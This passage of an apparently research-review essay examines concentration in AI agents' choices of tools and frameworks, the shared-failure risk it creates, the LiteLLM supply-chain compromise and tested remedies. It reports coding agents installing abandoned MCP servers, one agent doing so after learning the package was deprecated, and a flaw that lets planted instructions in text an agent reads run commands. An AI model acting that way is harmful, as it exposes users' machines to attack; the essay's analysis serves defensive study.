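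The comparison is rough because MusicLab's songs competed with one another and most MCP servers don't. A server that controls a web browser takes no users from one that looks up tide tables. If far more people need the browser server, downloads will be unequal even if users spread evenly across the servers for each job. Servers for software development and other IT work made up 68% of the servers in Stein's data but 90% of the downloads, so some of the concentration reflects what people use agents for.

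Stein also warns that downloads count installations, not calls. A developer who sets up an agent on a new virtual machine every day may add a download each time, but one who installs a server once and calls it a thousand times adds only one. The figures also leave out cached copies, private mirrors and servers that run remotely. Stein thinks they may mostly reflect what developers are trying out rather than what they run routinely. In Smithery's usage counts, which include remote servers, the share of IT tools was about 80%.

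Companies such as PayPal, Google and GitHub publish official servers, many of them for their own services. These servers had 5% of the tools but 45 million of the 78 million downloads. Someone who wants an agent to work with GitHub has an obvious reason to install GitHub's own server, wherever it ranks.

### Frameworks for building agents

Frameworks are a better comparison because they compete more directly. A framework is a library of ready-made code for things most agents need, such as calling tools and handling several steps in a row. *ADK Arena* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 popular Python frameworks. Five (LangChain, Anthropic's SDK, LangGraph, OpenAI Agents and PydanticAI) received over 93% of monthly downloads. LangChain alone had 233 million, more than the other four combined, so its share must be over 46%.

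Some of those downloads happen because someone chose a different framework. Five other frameworks, including LangGraph, list LangChain as a requirement and use its code, so installing any of them can also install LangChain components. But concentration is also high when measured by projects instead of downloads. About 280,000 GitHub projects depend on LangChain and 50,000 on Anthropic's SDK, while the median framework has fewer than 200 dependent projects.

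Huang and colleagues also tested how well the frameworks worked. Two coding agents, one running GPT-5.4 and the other Claude Opus 4.6, each wrote a program with every framework for each of four benchmarks. A program passed if it ran and could start on the benchmark's tasks. By their figures, 29 of the 40 programs written with the five most popular frameworks passed (73%), compared with 203 of the 368 written with the others (55%).

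The popular frameworks were therefore somewhat better for this purpose, but their popularity may be part of the reason. In another test, the researchers withheld all documentation and source code, so the coding agents had to rely on what they had learned in training. The frameworks the agents could still use correctly had a median download rank of 22, compared with 34 for those they couldn't. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the models' training data, which contains more code for popular frameworks.

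This would be feedback through training data, which Blankenstein and colleagues' experiment with extra training already suggested for APIs. The loop runs only once per generation of models, and the advantage it creates is real for anyone who will have an agent write their code.

On each of the four benchmarks, the highest-scoring program was built with a framework outside the five most popular. This is weak evidence against the popular frameworks, because there were 46 others, and one of them would usually have the highest score by chance.

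### Whether agents have alternatives

Heavy use of one tool can indicate herding only if users could have picked another. To map these alternatives, Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, extracted 1.33 million tools from the source code of servers listed on 17 marketplaces. They used language models to help sort 953,172 of them into 58,915 capabilities, each meant to contain tools that do the same thing to the same kind of resource. In a sample of 200 tools, 87% were in the right group, and 85% were comparable to another tool drawn from their group.

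Nearly all the tools (98.5%) had at least one alternative, and 74.1% had 20 or more. About a quarter of the capabilities had only one tool, but these account for only about 14,600 tools, or 1.5% of the total. For most common jobs, then, a lack of alternatives can't explain why everyone uses the same tool.

One of the capabilities, sending a message through Gmail, is offered by 18 tools. Their projects had between 0 and 1,015 GitHub stars, and the makers had last updated them between 15 and 480 days earlier. Most projects in the collection have almost no stars, with a median of two for projects with at least one unique capability and one for the rest. At such low counts, a handful of early users could change the order of a ranking.

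Tools that do the same job also differ in ways that should matter to a user:

- In 41% of the pairs that Tang and colleagues compared, one tool's main function was more than 2.5 times as complex as the other's.
- In 60% of groups, some projects were active and others were not.
- A security scanner flagged 1.6% of the tools it could check. In ten groups that the researchers examined closely, it flagged between 11% and 40% of the tools, but every group also contained tools with no alerts.

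Tang and colleagues picked those ten groups to cover every type of alert, so the groups are not typical, and an alert is only a possible fault. Still, an agent that takes the most popular tool without checking could miss a better one. Tang and colleagues did not test how often this happens, since they did not compare alerts or complexity with popularity.

The measured concentration of the market also depends on how finely researchers divide it. Stein put 67% of tools in a single IT systems domain, while Tang and colleagues put 15% in software development, partly because they had separate domains for infrastructure, data, security and other technical fields. A fair measure of concentration among rival tools would apply narrow groups like Tang and colleagues' to download data like Stein's.

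### What a coding agent picks when nobody shows it a ranking

A developer who tells a coding agent to add payments to a website often leaves the choice of payment service to the agent. Ong and Vikati (2026) measured these choices for Anthropic's coding agent in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*. They wrote 100 requests, such as "add user authentication", covering 20 kinds of tool. No request named a tool or included a ranking. For each of four small starter projects, they ran the suitable requests three times with each of three Claude models, resetting the project after every request. They could identify a main choice in 2,073 of the 2,430 responses.

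In July, they repeated the test with a newer model, Claude Fable 5, and published the results as *What Fable Actually Chooses* (2026).

| Job | Most frequent choice, three older models | Most frequent choice, Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated testing and release | GitHub Actions, 94% | GitHub Actions, 100% |
| Payments | Stripe, 91% | Stripe, 100% |
| Interface components | shadcn/ui, 90% | shadcn/ui, 52% |
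| Hosting | Vercel, 77% | Vercel, 50% |
| Databases | PostgreSQL, 58% | PostgreSQL, 53% |
| Managing an app's state | Zustand, 65% | TanStack Query, 53% |
| Caching | Redis, 42% | The agent's own code, 57% |

For real tools, these tests are the nearest equivalent to MusicLab's independent condition, though the agent could look at the project's existing code. Agents can evidently concentrate on one tool without seeing a ranking. The percentages are less precise than the number of responses suggests. The 94% figure for GitHub Actions is based on 162 choices, which came from five wordings of one request, four projects and three models from one company. The published confidence interval of 89% to 97% was calculated as if those choices were independent.

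A shared prior is the most likely explanation, but the agents weren't simply picking popular tools. None of the older models made Redux its main choice for managing an app's state, although Redux is well known and the models mentioned it 23 times. Ong and Vikati say they can't tell whether the agent favours a tool because it is better or because it appeared more often in the training data.

The choice also depended strongly on the project. The three older models always chose Vercel to host the JavaScript websites, but they chose Railway 82% of the time for the Python project. Differences between projects also explain the apparent fall of shadcn/ui from 90% to 52%. Fable 5 chose shadcn/ui all 11 times in one project and its rival Mantine all 10 times in another. Pooled together, these choices look like a divided market, even though the choice never varied within either project.

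Ong and Vikati compared the two tests in 19 categories, and the main choice changed in 6 of them. A tool can therefore lose much of its agent market when developers switch to a new model, even if no agent sees another's choice. This loss would look like a sudden cascade in download data.

Fable 5 also wrote its own code instead of using an outside tool in 21% of its choices, compared with 11% for the oldest model. For caching, the share rose from 0% to 57%. One reason Fable 5 gave was that the service Supabase requires an account and access keys that only a person can create. So ease of registration can decide a choice, regardless of quality or popularity. If agents write more small tools themselves, rankings will matter less for those jobs, though the agents' solutions may still be very similar.

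Ong and Vikati's firm, Amplifying, sells tests like these to tool makers. In the February test, Claude Code also extracted the choices from its own responses, which could have introduced errors.

### Agreement between different agents

Pinggy's *What AI Coding Agents Pick When You Let Them Choose Your Stack* (2026) describes a test of three coding agents by Armature, a company that helps makers of developer tools attract customers. Armature ran 16,893 sessions with Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor, and published data from 5,292 of them. All three agents chose the same tool for the same task in only 42% of cases. To add a voice assistant, for example, Claude Code chose Twilio, Codex chose an OpenAI service and Cursor chose Vapi.

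But 42% is a high rate of agreement for three agents. Three agents choosing at random among five tools would all agree 4% of the time. If each independently chose the same favourite 75% of the time, all three would choose it 42% of the time (0.75³). This rate is compatible with strong favourites in many categories. Agents chose Stripe for payments nine times out of ten, the leading database service 66% of the time and the leading storage service 45% of the time.

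The 42% is also consistent with Ong and Vikati's finding that their first three models shared a favourite in 18 of 20 categories. Those models all came from Anthropic, and two models can share a favourite and still often choose differently in individual cases.

Codex searched the web before choosing in 94% of sessions, Cursor in 67% and Claude Code in about 30%, though Claude Code's rate rose towards 80% in less familiar fields. An agent that searches could find current download counts or lists of popular tools, and its choice could then add to those counts. An agent that relies on memory can only reflect what was popular when its developer collected the training data. The search rates measure how often agents had the chance to follow a crowd, not how often they did. Codex usually restricted its searches to particular websites, which may have kept general rankings out of its results.

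Other details suggest that the agents considered facts about the tools. They often rejected the email service Mailgun after reading that its free plan kept data for only one day. They mentioned PayPal in 139 sessions but never chose it. If they simply picked the most familiar name, they should have chosen PayPal at least some of the time.

Armature describes the research as part of its work on getting products chosen by agents, so it had a commercial reason to show that these choices matter. Pinggy does not explain in detail how Armature decided which third of the sessions to publish.

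### Built-in tools and the choice of agent

Records of actual calls avoid the main weakness of download data. SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington site that analyses recorded sessions of coding agents, counts how often each agent called each tool. Each agent's top three tools made up most of its calls, 85.0% for Claude and 85.3% for Codex. Claude's top three were Bash, which runs commands (159,000 calls), Read (64,000) and Edit (37,000).

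This extreme concentration provides almost no evidence about herding, because the agents' makers include these tools with the software. The agents use them by default and never compare them with alternatives in a registry. The count may also miss the choices that matter, because Bash is so general. A single Bash command can install any of thousands of packages, but the record would show only another call to Bash.

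People also choose which agent to use. Stein searched the records of new MCP servers for signs of coding agents, such as settings files and notes that name an AI co-author. The share of new servers with such signs in their first month rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Claude accounted for 69% of all servers with these signs, Cursor and GitHub Copilot for 9% each, and Codex for 6%.

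Stein's method is more likely to detect agents that sign their work. In a check on 197 projects, a text detector flagged the documentation of 85 as written by AI, but Stein's method found signs of an agent in only 24 of those. The figures cover one group of developers up to early 2026. They count agents rather than models, and Cursor and Copilot can run models from several companies. They also don't show whether the developers consulted a leaderboard before choosing an agent.

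A widely used agent can make one tool dominant without any feedback. Suppose developers build 69% of new projects with one agent, and that agent chooses the same tool 90% of the time. The tool then gets 62% of new projects, even if every other agent avoids it.

### One history, several explanations

Suppose 80% of agents that browse the web use the same browser tool. The tool's quality, a shared prior, a vendor default or feedback could each have produced that share. We can't determine which from a registry, because it has no parallel worlds to compare, as MusicLab did.

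The explanations do make different predictions about how the share should change over time and between groups of users.

| Cause | What the records should show if this cause dominates |
|---|---|
| Quality | The tool wins tests in which names and counts are hidden, and it loses users if a rival overtakes it |
| Shared prior | Agents choose the tool without a list or web access, and its share changes when people switch models |
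| Vendor default | The share is high only among agents that come with the tool, and it drops if the vendor replaces it |
| Feedback | Equally good tools drift apart, and a lead that arose by chance brings in further users |

Testing these predictions requires more detail than a download total or the single number on a public leaderboard. As in the randomised registry experiment, a registry would need to record who or what made each choice and whether the tool stayed in use. It would also need to record the options shown, with their positions and counts, and whether the tool was a default.

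Researchers can partly make up for having only one history by studying many small markets. Tang and colleagues' groups of comparable tools could supply thousands of them. For each group, researchers would test the tools' quality and ask several models to choose with all counts hidden. They could then check whether early installations predict later ones better than quality and the models' preferences do. If early installations don't predict better, feedback is probably weak.

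Even if early installations predict later use, that won't prove feedback, because early users may have noticed a strength that the tests missed, or the publisher may have advertised. The most useful early leads to study are therefore those that tools gain by accident. For example, Anthropic's tool search loads up to five tools by default. The fifth and sixth results often match a query almost equally well, but the agent sees only the fifth. Comparing many such pairs would show how much visibility alone increases a tool's use. If the registry also ranked tools by use, researchers could see whether the extra calls moved the fifth tool further up the list.

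Researchers could also compare marketplaces, because the 124,267 servers in Tang and colleagues' collection appear in an average of about three listings each. If the marketplaces keep separate counts, they resemble MusicLab's separate worlds, and it would suggest feedback if different tools from the same set led in different marketplaces. But marketplaces attract different users, open at different times and may copy one another's listings, so researchers would have to compare tools that joined several marketplaces at about the same time.

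## How a shared choice becomes a shared failure

MusicLab had no counterpart to a broken tool, so its results can't show that agents who share one will fail together. Showing that requires a separate argument, based on how agents are distributed across tools and what makes the tools fail. The argument is the same whether herding or a shared prior produced that distribution.

### The same average loss with larger swings

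Suppose tool i serves a share sᵢ of all agents, and each tool fails on a given day with probability p, independently of the others. Let Xᵢ be 1 if tool i fails that day and 0 if it works. The share of agents hit is

L = Σᵢ sᵢXᵢ

Each Xᵢ is p on average and the shares add up to 1, so the average of L is p, however the agents are spread. Each Xᵢ has a variance of p(1 − p), which becomes sᵢ²p(1 − p) once Xᵢ is multiplied by sᵢ. The variances of independent quantities add up, so

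Var(L) = p(1 − p) × Σᵢ sᵢ²

The sum of squared shares is 0.10 when ten tools have equal shares, and 0.64 when one tool serves 80% of agents and nine others split the rest equally. If p is 1%, the standard deviation of L is 3.1 percentage points in the first case and 8.0 in the second.

In both markets, at least one tool fails on about one day in ten. With 1,000 agents, a single failure in the equal market stops 100 of them. In the lopsided market, it stops 800 if the leader fails but only about 22 if one of the small tools does. Half the agents in the equal market would stop on the same day only if five of the ten tools failed together. The chance of that on a given day is 2.4 in 100 million, or about once in 113,000 years. In the lopsided market, the leader's failure is enough, and that happens about once every 100 days.

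A feedback loop affects this risk by changing each product's share of sales. If feedback raised the leader of two equal products from 50% to 98% of sales, as the ACES estimates implied for GPT-4.1, the sum of squared shares would rise from 0.50 to 0.96. The variance is the same whichever product leads, so unpredictability has no direct effect on it. But nobody can inspect the future leader in advance without knowing which tool it will be.

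### Relaxing the assumptions

Some real tools fail more often than others, and their failures aren't always independent. The table shows the two markets with one assumption changed at a time.

| Assumption | Average share of agents hit, ten equal tools | Average share hit, one tool at 80% | Chance that half or more are hit, ten equal tools | Chance that half or more are hit, one tool at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
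| Every tool fails independently on 1% of days | 1% | 1% | 2.4 in 100 million | 1% |
| The leader fails a fifth as often | no leader | 0.36% | no leader | 0.2% |
| Overload makes the leader fail twice as often | no leader | 1.8% | no leader | 2% |
| An attacker also disables a most-used tool on 1% of days | 1.1% | 1.8% | 3.6 in 100 million | 2% |
| A hidden supplier causes a tenth of each tool's failures | 1% | 1% | 0.1% | 1% |

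A popular tool may be more reliable, since it tends to get more bug reports and maintenance. That would lower both the average loss and the chance of a large failure. But the leader would have to fail about a seventh as often as its rivals to bring the variance down to that of ten equal tools. Even then, its failures would stop 80% of agents about once every two years.

Popularity also doesn't guarantee that a tool is maintained. Zorz (2026), in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, reports that security researchers at Glow Labs found coding agents installing MCP servers whose makers had abandoned them. The abandoned packages they counted have had more than 17.3 million downloads since July 2025, and five are among the 100 most popular MCP packages on npm. Four high-severity flaws remain in the servers. The worst lets an attacker run any command on the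 user's machine by planting instructions in text that the agent reads.

Several agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, made the installations, using models from three companies. In 98% of the sessions, the agent appears to have taken the package's name from its training data, which suggests a shared prior rather than a live ranking. One agent looked up a package, learned that it was deprecated and installed it anyway. But Glow Labs examined only sessions that involved an abandoned server, so the figures don't show how often agents make this mistake. As of early November 2026, nobody had seen an attacker use the flaws.

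Overload has the opposite effect from reliability. It affects tools that run on their publishers' servers, since a locally installed program doesn't slow down when others install it too. It can also spread. If the leader in the lopsided market fails and its agents split evenly among the nine small tools, each of those receives five times its usual traffic. A backup is also of little use if every agent switches to the same one and it can't handle the traffic.

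Concentration also increases the harm an attacker can do, because an attacker can choose which tool to target. A random fault is as likely to hit a small tool as a large one, which is why the average loss didn't depend on the shares. Disabling one of ten equal tools stops 10% of agents, while disabling the leader in the lopsided market stops 80%. An attacker can also publish a harmful tool and make it look popular, as the false download counts on ClawHub showed.

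A hidden supplier is a component that apparently separate tools all depend on, such as a code library or a data centre. If the failures of every two tools have a correlation of ρ, the variance becomes

Var(L) = p(1 − p) × [ρ + (1 − ρ) × Σᵢ sᵢ²]

Spreading agents over more tools shrinks the second term but not the first, so it can't reduce the variance below ρp(1 − p). In the table's example, ρ is about 0.1. With ten equal tools, the supplier nearly doubles the variance but makes it about 40,000 times as likely that half the agents fail. Variance is therefore a poor guide to the worst days. In the lopsided market, the supplier changes little because the leading tool already exposes most agents to a single failure.

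The models behind agents can have hidden suppliers too. Infrastructure was the main cause of incidents in Microsoft's cloud services for language models, according to *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025). Two models with entirely different training could go down together if they ran in the same data centre.

### The compromise of LiteLLM

In March 2026, attackers targeted LiteLLM, a library that lets a program send requests to language models from many companies. Developers can use it to avoid depending on one model, but they then depend on LiteLLM. It had about 3.4 million downloads in a single day, according to Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys*. Other software, including coding agents, often installs it automatically, so developers may not know they depend on it.

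On 24 March, an attacker published two versions of LiteLLM containing code that stole passwords and access keys. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that they were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked them. People could get these versions without choosing LiteLLM, because agent frameworks and MCP servers might install it for them. A user comparing two such frameworks might have seen no sign that both used it.

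LiteLLM itself depended on a tool that its users didn't see. Extra checking normally makes a popular tool safer, but LiteLLM's developers believe the attack began with Trivy, the security scanner they used to check their software before publishing it. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) also connects the Trivy compromise to harmful versions of telnyx, another popular package.

The number of affected systems was probably far smaller than the daily downloads suggest. If downloads arrived evenly through the day, about 95,000 would fall within 40 minutes. Some of those would be repeated automatic installations, and others would request an older version. Users of LiteLLM's official container image were not affected because it pins its dependencies to exact versions. The short duration was also partly luck. According to Trend Micro, people noticed the harmful code because a bug made it start endless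 copies of itself and crash the machine.

Pinning a tool's version doesn't always pin the components it depends on. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) describes tests by the security company Corelight in which MCP servers with fixed versions still silently downloaded new dependencies. Two users who don't update their tools could therefore still receive the same faulty component.

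Nothing in these accounts suggests that a popularity ranking led developers to LiteLLM. The case is evidence only for the last step in the herding argument, that a shared component can expose many agents at once.

### Harm without a breakdown

Sharing a ranking can lower the quality of decisions even when nothing breaks. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this for two firms that each hire one candidate. Each firm either ranks the candidates itself or uses an algorithm's ranking, which is more accurate but the same for both firms. The firms choose in a random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available.

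If both use the algorithm, the second firm has to take the candidate whom the algorithm ranked second. If it makes its own ranking instead, it usually gets its own first choice, and the two firms' mistakes are less likely to coincide. Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem needs two conditions:

- When two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the one that either ranking puts first is better on average than the one it puts second.
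- The second firm does better, on average, when the first firm has used a less accurate ranking.

Under these conditions, there is always some algorithm that is more accurate than the firms' own rankings and that each firm does best to use, whether or not the other does. But the total quality of the people hired would be higher if neither firm used it.

For example, suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0. The firms' own rankings put the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. In the Mallows model, a standard model of noisy rankings that Kleinberg and Raghavan also use, each firm gains by switching to the algorithm. But the two people hired are worth a total of 2.47 on average if both firms use the algorithm, and 2.48 if both use their own rankings.

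The loss in this example is only about half a percent. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there "seems to not pose a grave risk" to overall welfare. It does not establish a limit for other models of monoculture.

The theorem also depends on options being scarce, and most tools are not. Only one firm can hire a given person, but thousands of agents can install the same package without forcing anyone to settle for the second-best. The theorem could apply to a service that accepts a limited number of requests, or to agents that use one ranking to book scarce appointments. For ordinary software, the main danger of sharing a choice is that many agents can fail together.

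### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Spreading agents across several tools helps less if the agents misuse those tools in the same way or overlook the same flaw when testing them. Researchers have measured how much language models' errors overlap, mostly on exam-style questions.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they picked among the wrong answers at random. In a separate set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

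Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms, each using a randomly selected model to rank job applicants and interviewing the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen independently. Some of the excluded applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so the firms' agreement may not all be error.

Question difficulty could produce the same pattern. Suppose one question in ten is hard, and every model fails on 80% of the hard questions and 5% of the others. Each model then fails on 12.5% of all questions, so if two models' errors were independent, both would fail on 1.6%. Instead, both fail on 6.6%, although neither influences the other and they share no particular weakness. The correlation between their errors is 0.46 across all questions, but zero within the hard group and within the rest.

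Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, tried to remove this effect from records of 395 models on 27,842 questions by adjusting for each question's difficulty. Before the adjustment, the median agreement beyond chance was 0.498. Afterward, the median correlation between models' remaining errors was −0.018, practically zero. The two figures are different measures, so they can't be directly compared, and only about 4% of model pairs had answered enough of the same questions to be included. In a new test of ten models on 1,500 questions, a small dependence of 0.068 remained.

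*Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) reports a similar result with 24 models. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern in the models' errors was a preference for certain answer letters, which came from one small model. After Ali corrected for this, the remaining structure was barely significant.

Agents may still fail together despite these results. If 1,000 agents face the same hard task on the same day, they may all fail, and changing their models won't help much. If they face different tasks at different times, the hard tasks won't coincide and will cause few simultaneous failures. But a common input, such as a faulty tool description or a wrong figure in a database, could still make the agents fail at the same time. In Zinner's tests of such inputs, a severe conflict in shared instructions made joint failures 4.3 times as frequent, but milder shared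 errors had at most a modest effect in an older set of models and no clear effect in a newer one.

Comparing models in pairs can also underestimate how often they all fail together. In Chen (2026), *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, all 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. Calculations based on the correlations between pairs predicted only 2.1% to 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be from 3.0% to 8.1%, but even 3.0% is above the prediction. A few problems that no model could solve would be enough to explain the excess, as a hidden supplier did in the ten-tool example.

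Choosing models from different families seems to offer only slight protection. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked how often two models both accept the same false claim. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the joint rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

If two models each accept 20% of false claims, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the joint rate from 9.8% to 8.2%. Gorbett and colleagues found the same fall in correlation when they paired 15 models across families instead of within them, using one method of reading a model's verdict from its internal activity. But the joint rate fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A more accurate model from the same family can therefore be a better safeguard than a less accurate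 one from another family.

### Agents that act at the same moment

In financial markets, agents can cause damage together even when no tool breaks, because their trades move prices. Ross, So and colleagues (*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, 2026) gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and looked at the part of each trade not explained by the gap between price and true value. These unexplained parts were correlated across models, and more strongly among more capable ones. Averaging over any number of models could remove only about half the variance of a single model. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference to the correlation, though the analysis had only 21 overlapping pairs.

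Agreement helped when the agents' information was right. In simulated markets, prices followed the true value more closely as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. But in markets with only language models, the pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline when every agent read comments claiming that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high. A shared ranking could likewise help agents when it is accurate and mislead all of them when it isn't.

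Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, built a larger simulation in which AI agents manage clients' savings in 20 American stocks. At the market shares measured for consumer chatbots, where one provider has about 80%, the agents' opinions varied about as much as those of two independent investors, however many clients they served. Spreading clients over an unlimited number of providers would raise the equivalent number of independent investors to only 3.5, because Kohli assumed that models from different companies partly agree.

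The effect of concentration depended on how many providers the false information reached. The market fell by up to 1.05% when it reached only the dominant provider, and by 0.19% when it reached only one of ten equal providers. When it reached every provider, the market fell by about 1.2% to 1.3%, whether one provider dominated or all ten were equal. Diversity protected the market from one provider's error but not from an error common to all, as the variance formula with a hidden supplier would suggest.

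The market-wide selling in the simulation happened because the same event triggered all the agents' automatic safety rules at once. These rules sell when prices become volatile, and giving the agents different thresholds for them cut the size of the worst sell-offs by 52%. Replacing the dominant provider with ten equal ones changed it by just 0.2%, well within the margin of error, so concentration also wasn't the cause. Kohli's agents followed fixed formulas and didn't run on language models, so the simulation shows what could happen under its assumptions, not what real agents do.

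Timing also mattered in the LiteLLM case, because the harmful versions reached only systems that fetched a new copy during a short window. Thousands of agents with the same tool are safer if they update on different days than if they all install each new version within an hour of its release.

### Stein's judgment and later events

Stein wrote in March 2026 that the structural risks of AI agents were "mostly theoretical" and had not yet materialised. These are harms from many agents acting at scale, such as simultaneous withdrawals that cause a bank run, or calls that flood an emergency line. Stein treated faults in widely used models as a separate risk.

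With the LiteLLM compromise in the same month, the risk from shared components became a documented event, but this was an ordinary software attack that would also have hit programs with no agent in them. In October, *Your AI agent is only as safe as the packages it downloads* (2026), a commentary by Mario Vuksan, described nearly all of the year's incidents with AI agents as having come through the software supply chain. The abandoned MCP servers pose the same kind of risk, though no attack through them is known yet.

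None of these events was a bank run or a cascade of agents reacting to one another. The evidence for those still comes from simulations, so Stein's judgment holds for collective behaviour but is out of date for shared components. It is harder to say how much harm those components have done. The 3.4 million daily downloads of LiteLLM and the 17.3 million downloads of abandoned servers measure how widely a fault could spread, not how many agents failed.

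## Tests of ways to reduce herding on a shared list

No one appears to have tried a remedy for herding in a live tool registry. Researchers have tested several with agents on fixed lists or exam questions, and economists have derived others for human crowds. These remedies act on different parts of the feedback loop: how an agent picks from a list, what the list displays, and which agents make the choices that others see.

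### Picking at random among suitable tools

An agent usually decides which tools can do a job and picks one of them in a single step. Blankenstein and colleagues split this step in two. A small model, Qwen3-14B, reads the request and the list and returns only the suitable tools. Software then picks one of these at random and passes it to the agent.

With GPT-4.1 mini as the agent, API bias fell from 0.338 to 0.108. At that level, about 11% of choices would still have to switch to a different API for every API to have an equal share. Position bias fell from 0.422 to 0.079, and the average of the two biases fell from 0.380 to 0.094.

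The researchers checked the filter on 1,000 more requests, each with eight candidate tools, of which two to five could do the job. Of the tools it returned, 99.6% were suitable, but it found only 88.6% of the suitable ones. It did worst when only two tools were suitable, finding 77% of them. Those misses matter most, because when the filter misses one of two suitable tools, the request always goes to the other.

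This method stops position and praise from affecting which suitable tool an agent picks. It should do the same for install counts, though the lists in the test didn't include them. It can't help a tool that never reaches the list. If a search returns the five most popular results, sampling evenly spreads agents over only those five. Many agents would also have to use the method. If only a tenth sampled evenly and the rest chose tools in proportion to their install counts, an early imbalance would fade extremely slowly. The method also adds a model call to every choice and ignores differences in quality among the suitable tools.

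Making the model's output more random is easier but reduces bias much less. When Blankenstein and colleagues raised the temperature of GPT-3.5 Turbo from 0 to 2, the average bias fell only from 0.350 to about 0.285.

Giving agents a random number to use as they like is also unreliable. In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) had 11 agents repeatedly choose between two sides and rewarded those on the less crowded one. Some agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest on a weaker model. With two Pro agents, giving every agent a private random number cut the correlation between the Pro agents' choices from 0.24 to 0.01. With six, the correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.09, but with three it hardly changed. According to the logs, few choices followed the number. Each condition had only one to three runs, so these figures are rough, but they support letting software make the random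 draw.

### Telling agents to resist the crowd

Wang added a system-prompt warning that some tools came from commercial partners. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then chose the tool with sales language 12 percentage points less often, but the other four models showed no detectable change. A "Sponsored" label on the listing worked better, lowering that tool's share by 26 to 34 points in four of the five models. Both tests were exploratory and concerned advertising, so they don't show how agents would respond to a warning about install counts. No one has measured the effect of deleting an instruction to prefer popular tools, such as the one in *find-skills*, though deleting it would be easy.

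Warnings against following others have a more general drawback. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo scored six methods on 23 models for resistance and receptivity. Resistance is how often a model keeps a correct answer when its peers unanimously give a wrong one. Receptivity is how often it drops a wrong answer when its peers unanimously give the right one. A model that never changed its answer would have perfect resistance and no receptivity.

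Across the five methods that had the model answer immediately, receptivity fell almost linearly as resistance rose. The strongest, Reflection, raised resistance by 7.9 points on a broad multiple-choice test but lowered receptivity by 15.3. It would therefore improve accuracy only if cases where the agent was right and the crowd wrong were about twice as common as the reverse. Hussain and Nielbo wrote their own instruction to avoid this trade-off, telling the model to change its answer only for a reason it could name. It raised resistance by 4.9 points and lowered receptivity by 10.7.

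The sixth method, reasoning through the question first, did better where the model could work out the answer. It raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6 in 20 subjects such as mathematics and physics, but had no clear effect on either in 37 subjects that depend on recall. Hussain and Nielbo expect that looking up a fact or calling a tool would help because it too gives the model evidence that doesn't come from its peers, but they haven't tested this. An agent choosing an email tool could get such evidence by sending a test message. In the song experiment, inspecting 12 songs instead of four made choices match the songs' appeal more closely, although most of the unpredictability remained.

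An agent could also record its own choice before it looks at the counts. *Silent Dissent* (2026) tested whether models stick to an earlier answer under pressure from peers. Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 8% of questions when it could see its earlier answer and on 89% when the researchers hid it. A Llama model, by contrast, gave in less when its answer was hidden. Developers would therefore have to test this remedy on each model they use.

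### Changing what the list shows

Listing tools in random order doesn't remove an agent's position bias, but it spreads the benefit evenly over the tools. It also stops popularity from determining position, which breaks any feedback loop that works through position alone, but visible counts can still influence agents. In the song experiment, sorting by popularity raised agents' divergence from their independent choices by 65%, according to Hashemi and colleagues, so shuffling a sorted list would remove only about two fifths of the total divergence. A registry with tens of thousands of entries can't shuffle all of them without making search useless. It could shuffle the results that match a query about equally well, but no one has tested this with agents.

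Hiding the counts on a shuffled list ends the feedback loop, because nothing an agent sees then depends on earlier choices. The independent condition of the song experiment used this setup, and choices there were predictable but still concentrated. No test has yet given agents a list sorted by popularity with the counts hidden, where position could keep the loop going.

A registry can also give agents better information than popularity for choosing a tool. Wang offered agents two tools. One had a numerical limit too low for the request, such as a maximum of 3 recipients for an email to 120 people, and its description contained praise. Wang then moved the limits out of the prose into separate labelled fields, with and without the praise beside them.

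| How the listings showed the limits | GPT-5.4 nano chose the capable tool | GPT-5.4 mini chose the capable tool |
|---|---|---|
| In prose, with praise for the weaker tool | 49% | 89% |
| In fields, with the sales text | 75% | 87% |
| In fields, without the sales text | 88% | 100% |

The fields helped nano mainly by weakening the praise. Even with prose descriptions, nano chose the capable tool 84% of the time when they contained no praise. For mini, only removing the sales text helped. Fields without sales text also made nano less sensitive to list order, reducing the gap between first and second place from 71 points to 20. On tasks that Wang held back until the analysis was final, nano still gained 25 points, and mini chose correctly in every format.

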